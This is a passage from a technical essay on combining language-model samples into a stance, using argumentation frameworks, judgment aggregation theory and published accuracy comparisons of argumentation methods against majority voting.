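They prove both for DF-QuAD on tree-shaped graphs, and report that quadratic energy satisfies stronger versions in which the strength must change. In one of their examples, a user noticed a fallacy in an attacking argument and lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the label from false to true, the correct answer. ArgLLM-App lets users change scores with a slider or add their own arguments. A council officer who knows that the proposal contains no exemption could set c to 0, which would lower the claim's strength to 0.40. Correcting a model through a follow-up prompt doesn't guarantee the direction of the change in this way.

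Contestability guarantees which way a correction moves the strength, but not that the correction is right, so a user who dislikes the ban can lower c just as easily. Each edit also makes the strength depend more on the user's opinion and less on the model's. That may be an improvement for someone deciding about the ban, but a researcher studying what the model holds should report the strength before any edits.

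### Why a strength is not a probability

A strength of 0.76 does not mean that the ban has a 76% chance of being the right policy, or that the model will say yes 76% of the time. Strengths are easy to mistake for probabilities because they run from 0 to 1 and the base scores may themselves be probabilities.

DF-QuAD's formula for combining arguments has the same form as the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. Gabbay and Rodrigues (2015), in *Probabilistic Argumentation. An Equational Approach*, examine a closely related rule and show that the multiplication is valid for probabilities only if the arguments are independent. The six copies of b are not independent, since one exemption answers all of them or none. If b has an 8% chance of standing, the chance that at least one copy stands is also 8%, not the 39% that the formula gives for six independent arguments.

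In a QBAF, influence also travels only in the direction of the arrows, whereas Potyka notes that with probabilities it usually travels in both directions. Suppose we learn that disabled residents have lost access under the ban. We should then be less confident that the exemption was real, but c keeps its 0.9 because b has no arrow to c.

Strengths can also break rules that someone might want degrees of belief to follow. *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information* (Hunter and Thimm, 2014) defines a coherence condition that belief in an argument and belief in its attacker must not sum to more than 1. Without c, b has a strength of 0.8 and the claim it attacks has a strength of 0.40, so their sum of 1.20 breaks the condition.

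### Uncertain graphs and degrees of belief

Probabilistic argumentation uses real probabilities. In one of its two main forms, the constellations approach, the uncertainty is about which graph is right. The researcher assigns a probability to each possible graph, applies one of Dung's rules to each, and adds up the probabilities of the graphs that give a particular verdict.

In the earlier attack graph for the car ban, a and b attack each other and c attacks b. If 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 are the independent probabilities that a, b and c belong in the graph, there are eight possible graphs. The grounded extension favours the ban when a is present and b is either absent or attacked by c, which has a probability of 0.6 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.55. It opposes the ban only when b is present without a or c, which has a probability of about 0.03. The remaining 0.42 is the probability that the result is undecided,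 which DF-QuAD's single figure of 0.76 does not show.

This approach suits language models well, because a new set of samples may contain different arguments and so produce a different graph. Polberg and Hunter's experiment also supports it, since people who read the same dialogue often disagreed about which statements were reasons for or against others. The disadvantage is that it takes much more computation, since twenty uncertain arguments allow about a million graphs, whereas a QBAF of that size needs one pass.

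The epistemic approach keeps one graph and assigns each argument a probability for how far someone believes it. Hunter and Thimm count an argument as believed above 0.5 and disbelieved below 0.5. Unlike Dung's rules, this approach allows someone to disbelieve an argument that nothing attacks. An officer who has read the proposal and found no exemption can give c a probability of 0.05 without adding a counterargument to the graph. When three arguments attack each other in a circle, Dung's rules accept none of them, but the epistemic approach allows someone to believe one and disbelieve the other two.

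The graph limits these beliefs without determining them. If belief in c is 0.9, coherence requires belief in b to be at most 0.1, but belief in a can be anywhere from 0 to an upper limit of at least 0.9. DF-QuAD always produces a definite number, partly because its formula includes choices that the arguments don't determine.

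## Whether verdicts on linked questions are consistent

A stance on the car ban usually rests on other claims, which a researcher can also ask the model about. Suppose the model answers three questions in each of nine new samples: whether the ban would cut pollution, whether it would preserve access for disabled residents, and whether it is justified. Suppose also that the ban is justified exactly when it would both cut pollution and preserve access. Even with this artificially simple rule, the verdicts on the three questions can be inconsistent.

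| Samples | Cuts pollution? | Preserves access? | Ban justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority verdict | Yes, 6–3 | Yes, 6–3 | No, 6–3 |

The majority verdicts violate the linking rule even though every sample satisfies it. A researcher who reported these verdicts would attribute to the model both the view that the ban would have the two effects that justify it and the view that the ban is unjustified. Drawing more samples won't fix this if the model's response distribution has the same three-way split.

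Legal scholars first noticed the pattern in courts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, retell a case in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Two find that there was a valid contract and two find that the defendant's conduct would breach it, but only one finds both and so would hold the defendant liable. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma. In their second example, which has three premises and a starker result, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each doubts a different one of the three reasons for the sacrifice, so two of the three accept each reason, yet all three vote against it.

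### Why other voting rules don't escape

May's theorem favours majority voting on a single yes-or-no question, but that case doesn't extend to linked ones. List and Pettit prove that a whole class of rules fails on them. They consider any rule that turns several sets of judgments into one set, and ask it to meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of individual judgments, as long as each individual's judgments are logically in order.
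- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No such rule can guarantee verdicts that are complete (they include each claim or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (they include whatever they imply). The theorem applies whenever the questions include two separate claims and their conjunction.

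Of the nine samples, six accept "cuts pollution", six accept "preserves access" and six accept "not justified". Anonymity and systematicity therefore require the rule to treat these three claims alike. If it accepts all three, the verdicts contradict the linking rule. If it accepts none, completeness makes it accept their negations, so it holds that the ban is justified but neither cuts pollution nor preserves access, which also contradicts the linking rule. The same argument works for two or more samples, given a suitable split. With five samples, it works if two accept both premises, one accepts only the first, one accepts only the second and one accepts neither.

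Nothing in this argument depends on which answers are true. Unlike most of the evidence about accuracy, it applies to policy stances in full.

### Giving up one of the conditions

Premise-based voting violates systematicity. The researcher counts the votes on pollution and access, accepts both premises, and concludes that the ban is justified. Conclusion-based voting counts only the votes on the ban and returns "no". No premise verdict supports that "no", because a majority of samples accepts each premise.

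The choice between them depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who asks this model about the ban will get "no" two times out of three, and conclusion-based voting reflects that. Premise-based voting gives the verdict implied by the model's usual views on the facts, which people can check against evidence. But it attributes to the model a stance found in only three of nine samples. List and Pettit point out that nothing marks some claims as premises and others as conclusions. A person who feels sure that the ban is wrong may reason backwards and decide that it must fail on pollution or access. So the researcher's choice of premises can determine the verdict.

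Dropping anonymity means letting one individual decide. For a language model, that would mean reporting a single sample. The result would be as consistent as that sample, but it would discard the other eight.

We can also drop universal domain if the samples line up in a certain way. List and Pettit call individuals unidimensionally aligned if they can be arranged in a row so that, on every question, all the yes answers are on one side and all the no answers are on the other. With an odd number of individuals, the majority verdicts then match those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent if that person's verdicts are. Samples that differ only in how optimistic they are about the ban would line up like this. The nine samples don't, because some express doubts about the ban's effect on pollution and others about its effect on access.

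### Requiring more than a majority

A researcher can also give up completeness and leave some questions undecided. List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, works out how large a majority this takes. Call a set of claims minimally inconsistent if it is inconsistent but becomes consistent once any one claim is removed. Let k be the size of the largest such set among the claims at issue and their negations. If every individual is consistent, accepting only the claims with support above

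(k − 1) / k

never produces a contradiction.

For the car ban, the three claims "cuts pollution", "preserves access" and "not justified" can't all be true together, so the rule accepts a claim only if more than two thirds of the samples support it. If all three claims had that much support, fewer than a third of the samples would reject each one. Those rejections couldn't cover every sample, so at least one sample would accept all three claims and contradict itself. Each claim has the support of exactly two thirds of the nine samples, which isn't enough. The rule therefore accepts nothing, and the model's stance is undecided on all three questions.

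The linking rule may also be disputed, since some samples might include affordability as a further condition for a ban. If the samples vote on the rule too, k rises to 4 and the threshold to three quarters. A council memo with ten claims that are inconsistent only when all ten are held together would need more than 90% agreement on each. List concedes that the requirement approaches unanimity as the set of questions grows, and suggests the weaker goal of ruling out contradictions among any k or fewer claims, even if larger ones remain. Support above (k − 1)/k always achieves this, even when the individuals' own views meet only that weaker standard. This suits models whose long answers may contain some distant contradiction.

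Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation By Quota Rules*, allow a different threshold for each claim. In the car-ban case, a researcher could require more than three quarters of the samples to accept each premise and only a simple majority to accept "not justified". If all three claims passed, less than a quarter of the samples would reject each of the two premises and less than half would reject "not justified". Together, these groups again could not include every sample.

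High thresholds can also produce verdicts that include two premises but leave out the conclusion that follows from them. If seven of nine samples accept each premise, both premises pass the two-thirds threshold, but as few as five samples may accept both, so the conclusion can miss the threshold. The researcher can add the missing conclusion without causing a contradiction, but doing so gives up systematicity.

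### Probabilities postpone the conflict

Reporting the frequencies avoids the contradiction. Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, observe that shares of support obey the laws of probability whenever the individuals' judgments are consistent and complete. Suppose each of the nine samples is a possible world with probability 1/9. Pollution falls in six of these worlds, access survives in six, and both happen in three. The figures 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 are therefore coherent, meaning that no set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss.

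This depends on each sample answering all three questions. If the researcher asks them in separate prompts, the frequencies may be inconsistent with one another. When each premise has a frequency of 2/3, consistent samples must give "justified" a frequency between 1/3 and 2/3, because two groups of that size overlap by at least a third of the samples. A frequency further outside this range than chance explains would mean that the separate answers cannot come from one population of consistent samples. As with other coherence tests, the researcher can check this without an answer key.

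The conflict returns when someone turns the probabilities into verdicts. A person who accepts every claim with a probability above one half will accept both premises and reject the ban, which is the same result majority voting gave. The best-known case is the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing. Someone who accepts any claim that likely will believe that each ticket will lose, while knowing that one will win.

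Dietrich and List prove that the difficulty is general. Outside some limiting cases, no rule for turning degrees of belief into beliefs can satisfy four requirements at once:

- it works for all coherent probabilities;
- the resulting beliefs are consistent and complete;
- whether to believe a claim depends only on that claim's probability;
- if all the probabilities are 0 or 1, the beliefs match them.

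If beliefs must be consistent and include everything they imply, but need not be complete, the one rule left is to believe only what is certain. Dietrich and List think the least bad options are to let the verdict on one claim depend on the probabilities of others, as premise-based voting does, or to require that beliefs include only some of what they imply.

A council can avoid this conflict by acting directly on the probabilities, but a researcher who wants to report a stance on each question still faces it.

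### When accepted arguments contradict each other

In argumentation, accepted arguments never attack each other, but this rules out only the conflicts that somebody has recorded as attacks. Suppose the samples yield one argument that the ban would cut pollution, another that it would preserve access, and a third that it is unjustified because similar bans proved unpopular. These are contradictory only when all three are taken together, so a model that compares arguments in pairs could find no attacks. The grounded extension would then contain all three.

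Structured argumentation deals with this by building arguments from strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeasible rules, which usually hold. *Rationality Postulates* (Caminada, 2017) discusses an example in which John wears a ring, so he is probably married, but he also goes to nightclubs regularly, so he is probably a bachelor. The strict rules are that married people have a spouse and bachelors don't. If the only conflict is between the claims that John has a spouse and that he doesn't, the grounded extension accepts both that he is married and that he is a bachelor, but leaves open whether he has a spouse.

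Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, used such failures to criticise existing systems. The standards that came out of this work are known as rationality postulates:

- Direct consistency: the accepted conclusions never include both a claim and its negation.
- Closure: whatever follows from accepted conclusions by strict rules is also accepted.
- Indirect consistency: applying the strict rules to accepted conclusions never yields a contradiction.

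The usual way to meet these requirements is to add the transposed versions of every strict rule. The rule "if the ban cuts pollution and preserves access, it is justified" has two: "if it cuts pollution but is not justified, it does not preserve access" and "if it preserves access but is not justified, it does not cut pollution". Any two of the three arguments then combine to attack the third.

Caminada gives an example with the same structure, in which three friends all want to ride a two-seat tandem. This example has three preferred extensions, each with a different pair of riders. For the car ban, the three preferred extensions are the three answer patterns in the table of nine samples. The grounded extension leaves every question undecided, as the two-thirds threshold did, so argumentation shows the conflict here but doesn't resolve it.

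ASPIC+, a widely used system of this kind, satisfies all three postulates under the grounded and preferred rules, among others. For this, the strict rules must be consistent and include their transposed versions, and the system must compare the strengths of arguments in a suitable way. It must also use restricted rebuttal, where an argument may directly contradict a conclusion only if a defeasible rule produced that conclusion. Without this restriction, the guarantee holds only for the grounded rule, and the tandem example has another preferred extension in which all three friends ride.

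Restricted rebuttal can feel unnatural. Caminada imagines John saying that Bob will attend two conferences, and Mary replying that Bob's budget covers only one trip. Under this rule, Mary's objection doesn't count until she names the conference Bob will miss. Similarly, a sample that opposes the ban doesn't count as an objection if it doesn't specify which premise fails.

Two more postulates, non-interference and crash resistance, require that a dispute not affect conclusions about unrelated matters. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. If John says the coffee contains sugar and Mary says it doesn't, a program that uses classical logic can combine the two claims into an argument against tomorrow's weather forecast. Under the grounded rule the forecast is then no longer accepted. In the same way, an argument about bus fares could lose acceptance because two samples disagree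 about whether the proposal contains an exemption. Under the preferred rule the forecast stays accepted, unless John and Mary each also admit to being unreliable.

Meeting all five postulates has proved difficult. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (Cramer and Friese, 2026) reports an error in the proof behind one earlier attempt, and presents a system that satisfies all five under a version of the preferred rule without restricting rebuttal. The system records which arguments jointly imply which others. If an implied argument is rejected and all but one of the arguments that imply it are accepted, the remaining one is rejected too, unless that would mean rejecting a stronger argument in favour of a weaker one.

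These guarantees cover only the rules that someone has written down. If nobody states that a ban with both effects is justified, the contradiction will go undetected. Language models are still unreliable at writing formal rules and reasoning with them. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) tests models on 1,440 problems based on ASPIC+, such as turning a description into formal rules or predicting which claims a new fact would overturn. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completely solved 45.0% of the problems, including 57.5% of the simplest third and 35.0% of the most complex third. Training raised a small Qwen model's score from 20.4% to 53.3% on new problems. A program can do the computing, but a model or a person still has to find the rules in ordinary prose.

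### Letting votes choose among defensible positions

Voting and argumentation can also be combined. In *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, Caminada and Pigozzi want a group position that every member can defend without arguing against their own beliefs. Even a consistent majority verdict can fail this test, because outvoted members have to defend a decision they think is wrong.

In their method, each participant labels every argument accepted, rejected or undecided. The sceptical operator keeps a label only if every participant gave it. The credulous operator keeps an acceptance or rejection if at least one participant gave it and nobody gave the opposite. Both operators then reset to undecided any label that the rest of the result cannot support. The super-credulous operator adds whatever the credulous result implies. Suppose seven of ten samples accept the pollution argument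 and reject the access objection, while the other three are undecided on both. The sceptical result is undecided, and the credulous result accepts the pollution argument. A single sample with the opposite labels would make both results undecided.

The group can also lose a verdict that every sample shares. For example, every sample might reject the access objection, half because the proposal exempts disabled residents and half because it exempts nobody but provides a door-to-door shuttle. These two replies contradict each other, so the group accepts neither. Nothing then defeats the objection, and it goes back to undecided. This caution makes sense for colleagues who must defend a joint decision in public. That reason doesn't apply to samples, so the case for compatibility is weaker for them.

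Participants may also disagree about which arguments attack which. In *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, Chen and Endriss study rules for merging several attack graphs into one, and show that a majority vote on each attack can produce a cycle. Suppose a model extracts the attacks three times, finding that A attacks B and B attacks C in the first run, that B attacks C and C attacks A in the second, and that C attacks A and A attacks B in the third. Two arguments are acceptable in each of these graphs, but none is acceptable in the majority graph, which contains all three attacks. Chen and Endriss prove that some rules preserve some of the properties on which all the graphs agree, but only a dictatorship, which copies one participant's graph, preserves the most demanding ones. It seems safer to evaluate each extracted graph separately and report how often each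 verdict occurs.

A more promising combination uses the graph to find the defensible positions and the votes to choose among them. In *Collective Satisfaction Semantics for Opinion Based Argumentation*, Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues let each participant vote for or against every argument, or abstain. One of their rules scores each extension by the number of votes that agree with it minus the number that disagree, and selects the one with the highest score.

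Using votes to choose between preferred extensions fixes a weakness of the grounded rule, which can leave the ban undecided even when the votes are 99 to 1 against it. When there are two preferred extensions, the one against the ban wins the vote. Adding the exemption to the graph leaves only one preferred extension, so the votes no longer matter. It seems sensible to use votes only when more than one preferred extension remains, although an invented exemption would still override any number of votes.

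For the nine samples, even this rule can't decide. If they vote on the claims, the three consistent positions get exactly the same score.

Samples are also hard to count as votes, because they mention a few arguments and omit the rest. Another of Rossie and colleagues' methods deletes an attack if the attacker has a lower share of favourable votes than its target. In the original ten samples about the ban, if an omission counts as a vote against, the exemption has a share of 10% and the objection 60%, so the method deletes the exemption's attack on the objection. It then accepts both the objection and the exemption that answers it. If an omission counts as an abstention, in the simplest version all three arguments have a share of 100%, so every attack stays and the result favours the ban. A researcher should therefore have the model judge each argument explicitly before using such a method.

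Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, apply related rules to a real debate about electoral reform in Canada. They selected eight comments, added the attacks between them by hand, and found eight preferred extensions. Fourteen voters were inconsistent, approving both the claim that first-past-the-post elections give more stable government and a conflicting claim that proportional representation gives longer-lasting policies. The rules select a few extensions rather than forcing one verdict, so that each voter finds as many of their approved arguments as possible in at least one extension. A researcher could report a divided model in the same way, as two or three coherent positions.

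In *Truth-Tracking Evaluation in Opinion-Based Argumentation*, Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues (2026) tested how well such rules find the truth when there is one. They generated 726 graphs, picked one extension of each as the truth, and created votes that matched it to a chosen degree. With five votes at 60% reliability, majority voting on each argument never recovered the exact truth, while the rule based on agreement minus disagreement did so 50–60% of the time. With 100 votes, that rule exceeded 95%, well ahead of majority voting, for which the paper reports 25% in one passage and about 70% in another. Caminada and Pigozzi's super-credulous operator did poorly unless the votes were unanimous.

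The test favours methods that use the graph, because the truth was always one of the graph's extensions and majority voting could return sets that are not extensions. Rossie and colleagues also say they model questions of fact, not preference. Their result supports using arguments to combine noisy judgments about pollution or access when the graph is right, but it gives no reason to think the selected stance on the ban is correct.

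### Repairing answers with a constraint solver

Researchers have also tried to correct inconsistent answers directly. The common method gives each answer a weight, usually the model's confidence, and lists the logical links between answers. A program called a weighted MaxSAT solver then looks for truth values that respect the links while changing answers with the least total weight. If the links have weights too, the solver may break a doubtful one.

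Three systems established the approach. BeliefBank (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a model's answers to simple factual questions, used a solver to change the ones that clashed, and included relevant stored answers when asking the model new questions. This improved both consistency and accuracy. ConCoRD (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) used a second model to estimate which answers supported or contradicted each other, and raised one model's accuracy on questions about images by 5 percentage points. Maieutic prompting (Jung, Qin and colleagues, 2022) had a model explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false, then explain those explanations, and solved for the most consistent set. It was up to 20% more accurate than earlier prompting methods on true-or-false questions that needed common sense. All three systems were tested on much weaker models than today's,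 using questions with known answers.

More recent systems use argumentation to repair inconsistencies. Deveci and colleagues describe two from 2026. In LLM-ASPIC+, a language model does the initial reasoning and an ASPIC+ program resolves the conflicts. ARGUS turns a model's explanation of its answer into an argumentation framework and, when new evidence requires a different verdict, computes the smallest change to the framework that produces it.

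Using a solver doesn't resolve the discursive dilemma. With the nine samples' frequencies as weights, reversing any one of the three majority verdicts carries the same penalty, so the solver's choice among them is arbitrary. Unequal weights break the tie, but not always in a reasonable way. Suppose the model is 70% confident that the ban would cut pollution, 80% confident that it would preserve access and 95% confident that it is unjustified. The repair with the smallest penalty is to reverse the least certain answer and conclude that pollution wouldn't fall. That makes sense when all the answers are factual, but here the model's opposition to the ban has overridden its estimate of what the ban would do. A researcher can prevent this by fixing the factual answers first and letting the solver change only the stance, which is premise-based voting again.

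## Whether arguing gives more accurate answers than counting

In the car ban example, one argument about an exemption reversed a six-to-four vote. To test whether such reversals usually improve accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers, so they use decided debates, medical claims, and past forecasts that can now be checked. Most of their experiments compare arguing with a single direct answer from the model, and few compare it with a vote, which is often more accurate than a single answer.

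### A comparison on 2,186 debates

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* comes closest to the comparison needed here. It takes six collections of real debates and discussions, removes any announcement of the result, and asks a yes-or-no question about how each debate or discussion ended. For example, it asks whether a reply in an online discussion changed the original poster's mind, whether the petitioner won at the Supreme Court, or whether Wikipedia's editors decided to delete an article.

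DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model that generates text, answered in several ways. A second model, Perplexity Decider, only returns a score for each permitted answer.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One direct answer from DeepSeek | 74.38% |
| One DeepSeek answer after step-by-step reasoning | 75.62% |
| Majority of five samples | 76.44% |
| Perplexity Decider's score alone | 76.99% |
| ArgLLM, shallow version | 65.69% |
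| ArgLLM, deeper version | 64.64% |
| Qnt-Arg, shallow version | 78.32% |
| Qnt-Arg, deeper version | 78.41% |

ArgLLM, in which a model writes and scores arguments for and against a claim, did 11 to 12 points worse than the vote, while Qnt-Arg, the study's own method, did 2 points better. Both calculate the claim's strength with DF-QuAD, but Qnt-Arg writes its arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate. It also scores an argument's quality separately from its bearing on the target, and sets the claim's initial strength to Perplexity Decider's score instead of 0.5.

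A lead of 2 points is 43 debates out of 2,186. The percentages for each collection imply that 38 of those 43 come from one set of Chinese debates, where Perplexity Decider alone beat the vote by 31 debates. On the Supreme Court cases, voting beat the deeper Qnt-Arg, 83.6% to 81.0%.

### What earns the two points

The deeper Qnt-Arg falls to 74.75% when the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, and to 75.30% when it starts at DeepSeek's own score. Both are below the vote, so Qnt-Arg won only with help from a second model, which the vote didn't have. Even with that help, Qnt-Arg drops to 76.72%, about level with voting, when the two scores for each argument are merged into one.

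The fairest comparison uses DeepSeek alone. Its direct answers were right 74.38% of the time. Adding arguments raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and voting raised it by 2.1. Voting also takes less work because it needs only five samples, while the deeper Qnt-Arg needs six arguments for a two-speaker debate and then has to score them all. The study did not test setting the claim's starting score to the share of yes answers among the samples, which would have shown whether arguments add anything to a vote.

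The arguments seem to help, because adding them raised Perplexity Decider's accuracy from 76.99% to 78.41%. Combining them with the formula was also more accurate than the alternatives. DeepSeek was right 75.07% of the time when it gave its own verdict after reading the same arguments, the graph, the scores and Perplexity Decider's starting figure. Counting which side each speaker's argument took gave 71.82%, though this was not much like a vote of independent samples, since the model wrote each argument from an assigned speaker's viewpoint.

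Arguing helped mostly where the direct answer was uncertain. When Perplexity Decider was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The reported change in accuracy implies that this group contained about 1,270 debates, so the other 900 or so must have produced a net gain of 39 correct answers. On this evidence, it makes sense to use argumentation only when a model's direct answers are divided, as they are on the car ban.

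But even the debates about policy do not test whether the policy is right. In a public debate on allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, Perplexity Decider gave the "for" side a 0.385 chance of gaining more support from the audience. In two rebuttals, the model argued that emotional stories from opponents of the drugs would not win over undecided listeners. These rebuttals raised the graph's final strength from 0.49 to 0.53, which made its prediction correct. That prediction was about what would persuade the audience, and it could be correct whether or not the drugs should be allowed.

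### When the grounded extension keeps everything

The same study tested accept-or-reject argumentation on factual claims, using passages from the web as arguments. If two passages contradict each other, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other. The model then reads all the passages, their scores, and a list of those in the grounded extension. In one example, a headline said a hot pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus, but the report beneath it said vomiting had torn the oesophagus. The report's passage scored higher (0.62 against 0.40), so it defeated the headline, and the model correctly answered that the pepper had not burned the hole.

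Such conflicts were rare. With ten passages per claim, the grounded extension kept every passage in 73% of cases on one test set, 82% on another and 94% on the third. In those cases, the list of accepted passages could not help the model tell the passages apart. On the set with the most conflict, adding only the list lowered accuracy from 78.23% to 76.72%. Adding only credibility scores raised it to 78.52%, and adding both raised it to 80.33%.

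These factual claims had no vote to compare with. On the debates, this method reached 75.39%, a percentage point below the vote. Repeated samples about a policy are more likely to cause the reverse problem, an empty extension, if the researcher treats opposite answers as attacking each other.

### One argument for each side

ArgLLM's poor result in that study is less surprising given its results in the original tests. Freedman and colleagues used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, on common misconceptions, general knowledge that takes several steps of reasoning, and medicine. They tested seven models on all three sets and GPT-4o on the medical one, but did not test voting. They describe ArgLLM's accuracy as comparable to that of step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over the 22 combinations of model and test set, step-by-step reasoning scored 68.9%, while the shallow ArgLLM scored 66.7%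 when the claim started at the model's own confidence and 61.0% when it started at 0.5. Guessing would score 50%. The version that starts from the model's confidence beat step-by-step reasoning in only four of the 22 combinations.

The neutral version is the most revealing because its verdict depends only on which of two arguments gets the higher score. Its accuracy is therefore roughly how often a model scores its argument for the right answer above its argument for the wrong one. GPT-4o did this for 74% of the medical claims, although it judged 85% correctly when asked directly. Apparently a model can argue for the wrong answer well enough that it then scores that argument higher.

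Better scores might fix this. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared the usual method, asking the model how confident it is in each argument, with semantic entropy and two other methods that draw ten samples and measure how well they agree:

- Eccentricity places the samples on a map by similarity and measures how far they lie from the centre.
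- LUQ (long-text uncertainty quantification) measures how far the samples imply or contradict one another.

Three models, three test sets and four versions of ArgLLM made 36 configurations. Stated confidence gave the best accuracy in 25 of them, including one tie, and was not significantly worse than the best in the other 11. LUQ came first or tied in ten, and the other two methods in one each. When the claim started at 0.5, Gemma 2 with semantic entropy or eccentricity scored between 45% and 56%, no better than chance. The models were small, and Zhou and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

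For direct answers, by contrast, Matta and colleagues found that sample agreement was a better guide than stated confidence. The difference probably lies in what the samples contain. If a model gives the same date ten times, that is some evidence for the date, but a model that has to attack a claim may repeat a bad argument ten times because it has no other. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that agreement is harder to measure in long texts, and that converting the raw measurements into scores between 0 and 1 added errors.

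This is some evidence against using sample frequencies as base scores for the car ban, but it is indirect, because these experiments sampled arguments requested for one side, while the ten answers about the ban were spontaneous.

### Training a model to score arguments

Researchers can train a model to score arguments instead of just asking it for scores. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* does this without anyone grading individual arguments. The system scores the arguments for and against a claim, uses DF-QuAD to calculate the claim's strength from those scores, and compares that strength with the right answer, which is 1 for true, 0 for false and 0.5 for uncertain. DF-QuAD is smooth enough for the training procedure to work out how each argument's score contributed to the error and adjust the scorer accordingly.

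The tests used Qwen3-8B and three possible verdicts. One test set had 750 claims, divided equally among true, false and uncertain. The other had 1,746 real-world claims, and its accuracy figures are averages over the three verdicts.

| Method | 750 claims | 1,746 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Best direct answer after training | 65.9% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, every score 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
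| Arguments, scores stated by the model | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments, best trained scorer | 67.7% | 47.1% |

The best trained method differs between the two columns, for both direct answers and scorers. Training the scorer raised accuracy by 9.2 points on the first set and 6.5 on the second, which put argumentation slightly ahead of the best direct answer on one set and slightly behind it on the other. Training the model to write better arguments raised accuracy by only 0.6 and 2.0 points. So untrained argumentation seems to be weak mainly because of its scoring.

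The researchers again did not compare the method with a vote, and the training needs claims with known answers. The treatment of disputed claims also limits how far the result applies to policy. The "uncertain" claims in the first test set came from a collection of debate topics. The researchers removed statements of opinion, partly by dropping any that contained the word "should", which would exclude a claim like "The city should ban private cars".

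### Putting several models' arguments in one graph

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did include a vote, among three different models rather than repeated samples of one. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini each wrote arguments about a claim, the system put all the arguments in one graph, and GPT-4o mini scored them. The claims came from the three sets that Freedman and colleagues built.

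| Method | Misconceptions | General knowledge | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini also scores the claim | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

The second row shows the shallow version and the last row the deeper one, since those did better in each case. With a neutral start, MArgE beat the vote on two of the three sets, by 5.3 and 1.0 points. But GPT-4o mini had scored MArgE's arguments, and it is much more accurate than any of the three models that voted. When GPT-4o mini also scored the claim, MArgE gained about 13 points on average and was usually close to GPT-4o mini's accuracy alone.

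Ng and colleagues also found that merging arguments that different models had in common lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 points. In theory merging should help, since repeating an argument doesn't make it better. The effect is small, but it fits the idea that when several models make the same factual point, the repetition is some evidence for it.

Across these studies, much of the accuracy comes from the score at which the claim starts:

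| Method | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, starting from a direct judgement | Direct judgement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM, average of 22 combinations | 61.0% | 66.7% | 66.4% |
| Qnt-Arg with DeepSeek's score | 74.8% | 75.3% | 74.4% |
| Qnt-Arg with Perplexity Decider's score | 74.8% | 78.4% | 77.0% |
| MArgE, deeper version, average of three sets | 64.9% | 79.1% | 78.5% |

Adding arguments to the direct judgement gains 0.3 to 1.4 points in every row. That may be worth having, but it is less than the 2.1 points DeepSeek gained from a vote of five.

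Forecasting is a partial exception. *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) tested six models on questions from two forecasting sites, 2,923 from Good Judgment Open and 388 from Metaculus. A neutral start often did better than the model's own confidence. With Llama 3 on the Metaculus questions, for example, the shallow version scored 81% from a neutral start and 65% from the model's confidence. The model's confidence may have been less useful because a model has little direct knowledge of events after its training. News articles also helped, raising Gemma 2's score from 68% to 81% on the same questions.

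Combining two models' graphs gave mixed results. Llama 3 alone was 81% accurate, but when Gorur and colleagues paired it with each of four weaker models and averaged the scores of similar arguments, the pairs were only 61% to 68% accurate. Other pairs were more accurate than either member alone. Gorur and colleagues compared the pairs only with single argumentative systems, so the results don't show whether voting or asking a model directly would have forecast better. Accuracy can also overstate a forecaster's skill when most of the events never happen, because always answering no then scores well.

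### Why debate may add nothing to a vote

Researchers have compared voting with free debate much more directly. In a free debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, revise their own, and vote after a few rounds. Free debate uses no graph or semantics. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the benefit comes from the discussion and how much from the final vote.

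The experiments used five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, with three debate formats and two, three or five rounds. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1% accuracy, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote without debate 76.9%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Longer debates were usually no more accurate than shorter ones.

Qwen's result depends heavily on mathematics. On arithmetic problems, voting scored 99%, while the form of debate that did best overall scored 76%. On the five sets other than arithmetic and school mathematics, that form of debate averaged about 70% and voting 69%. With Llama, voting still led on those five sets, by 66.1% to 64.6%.

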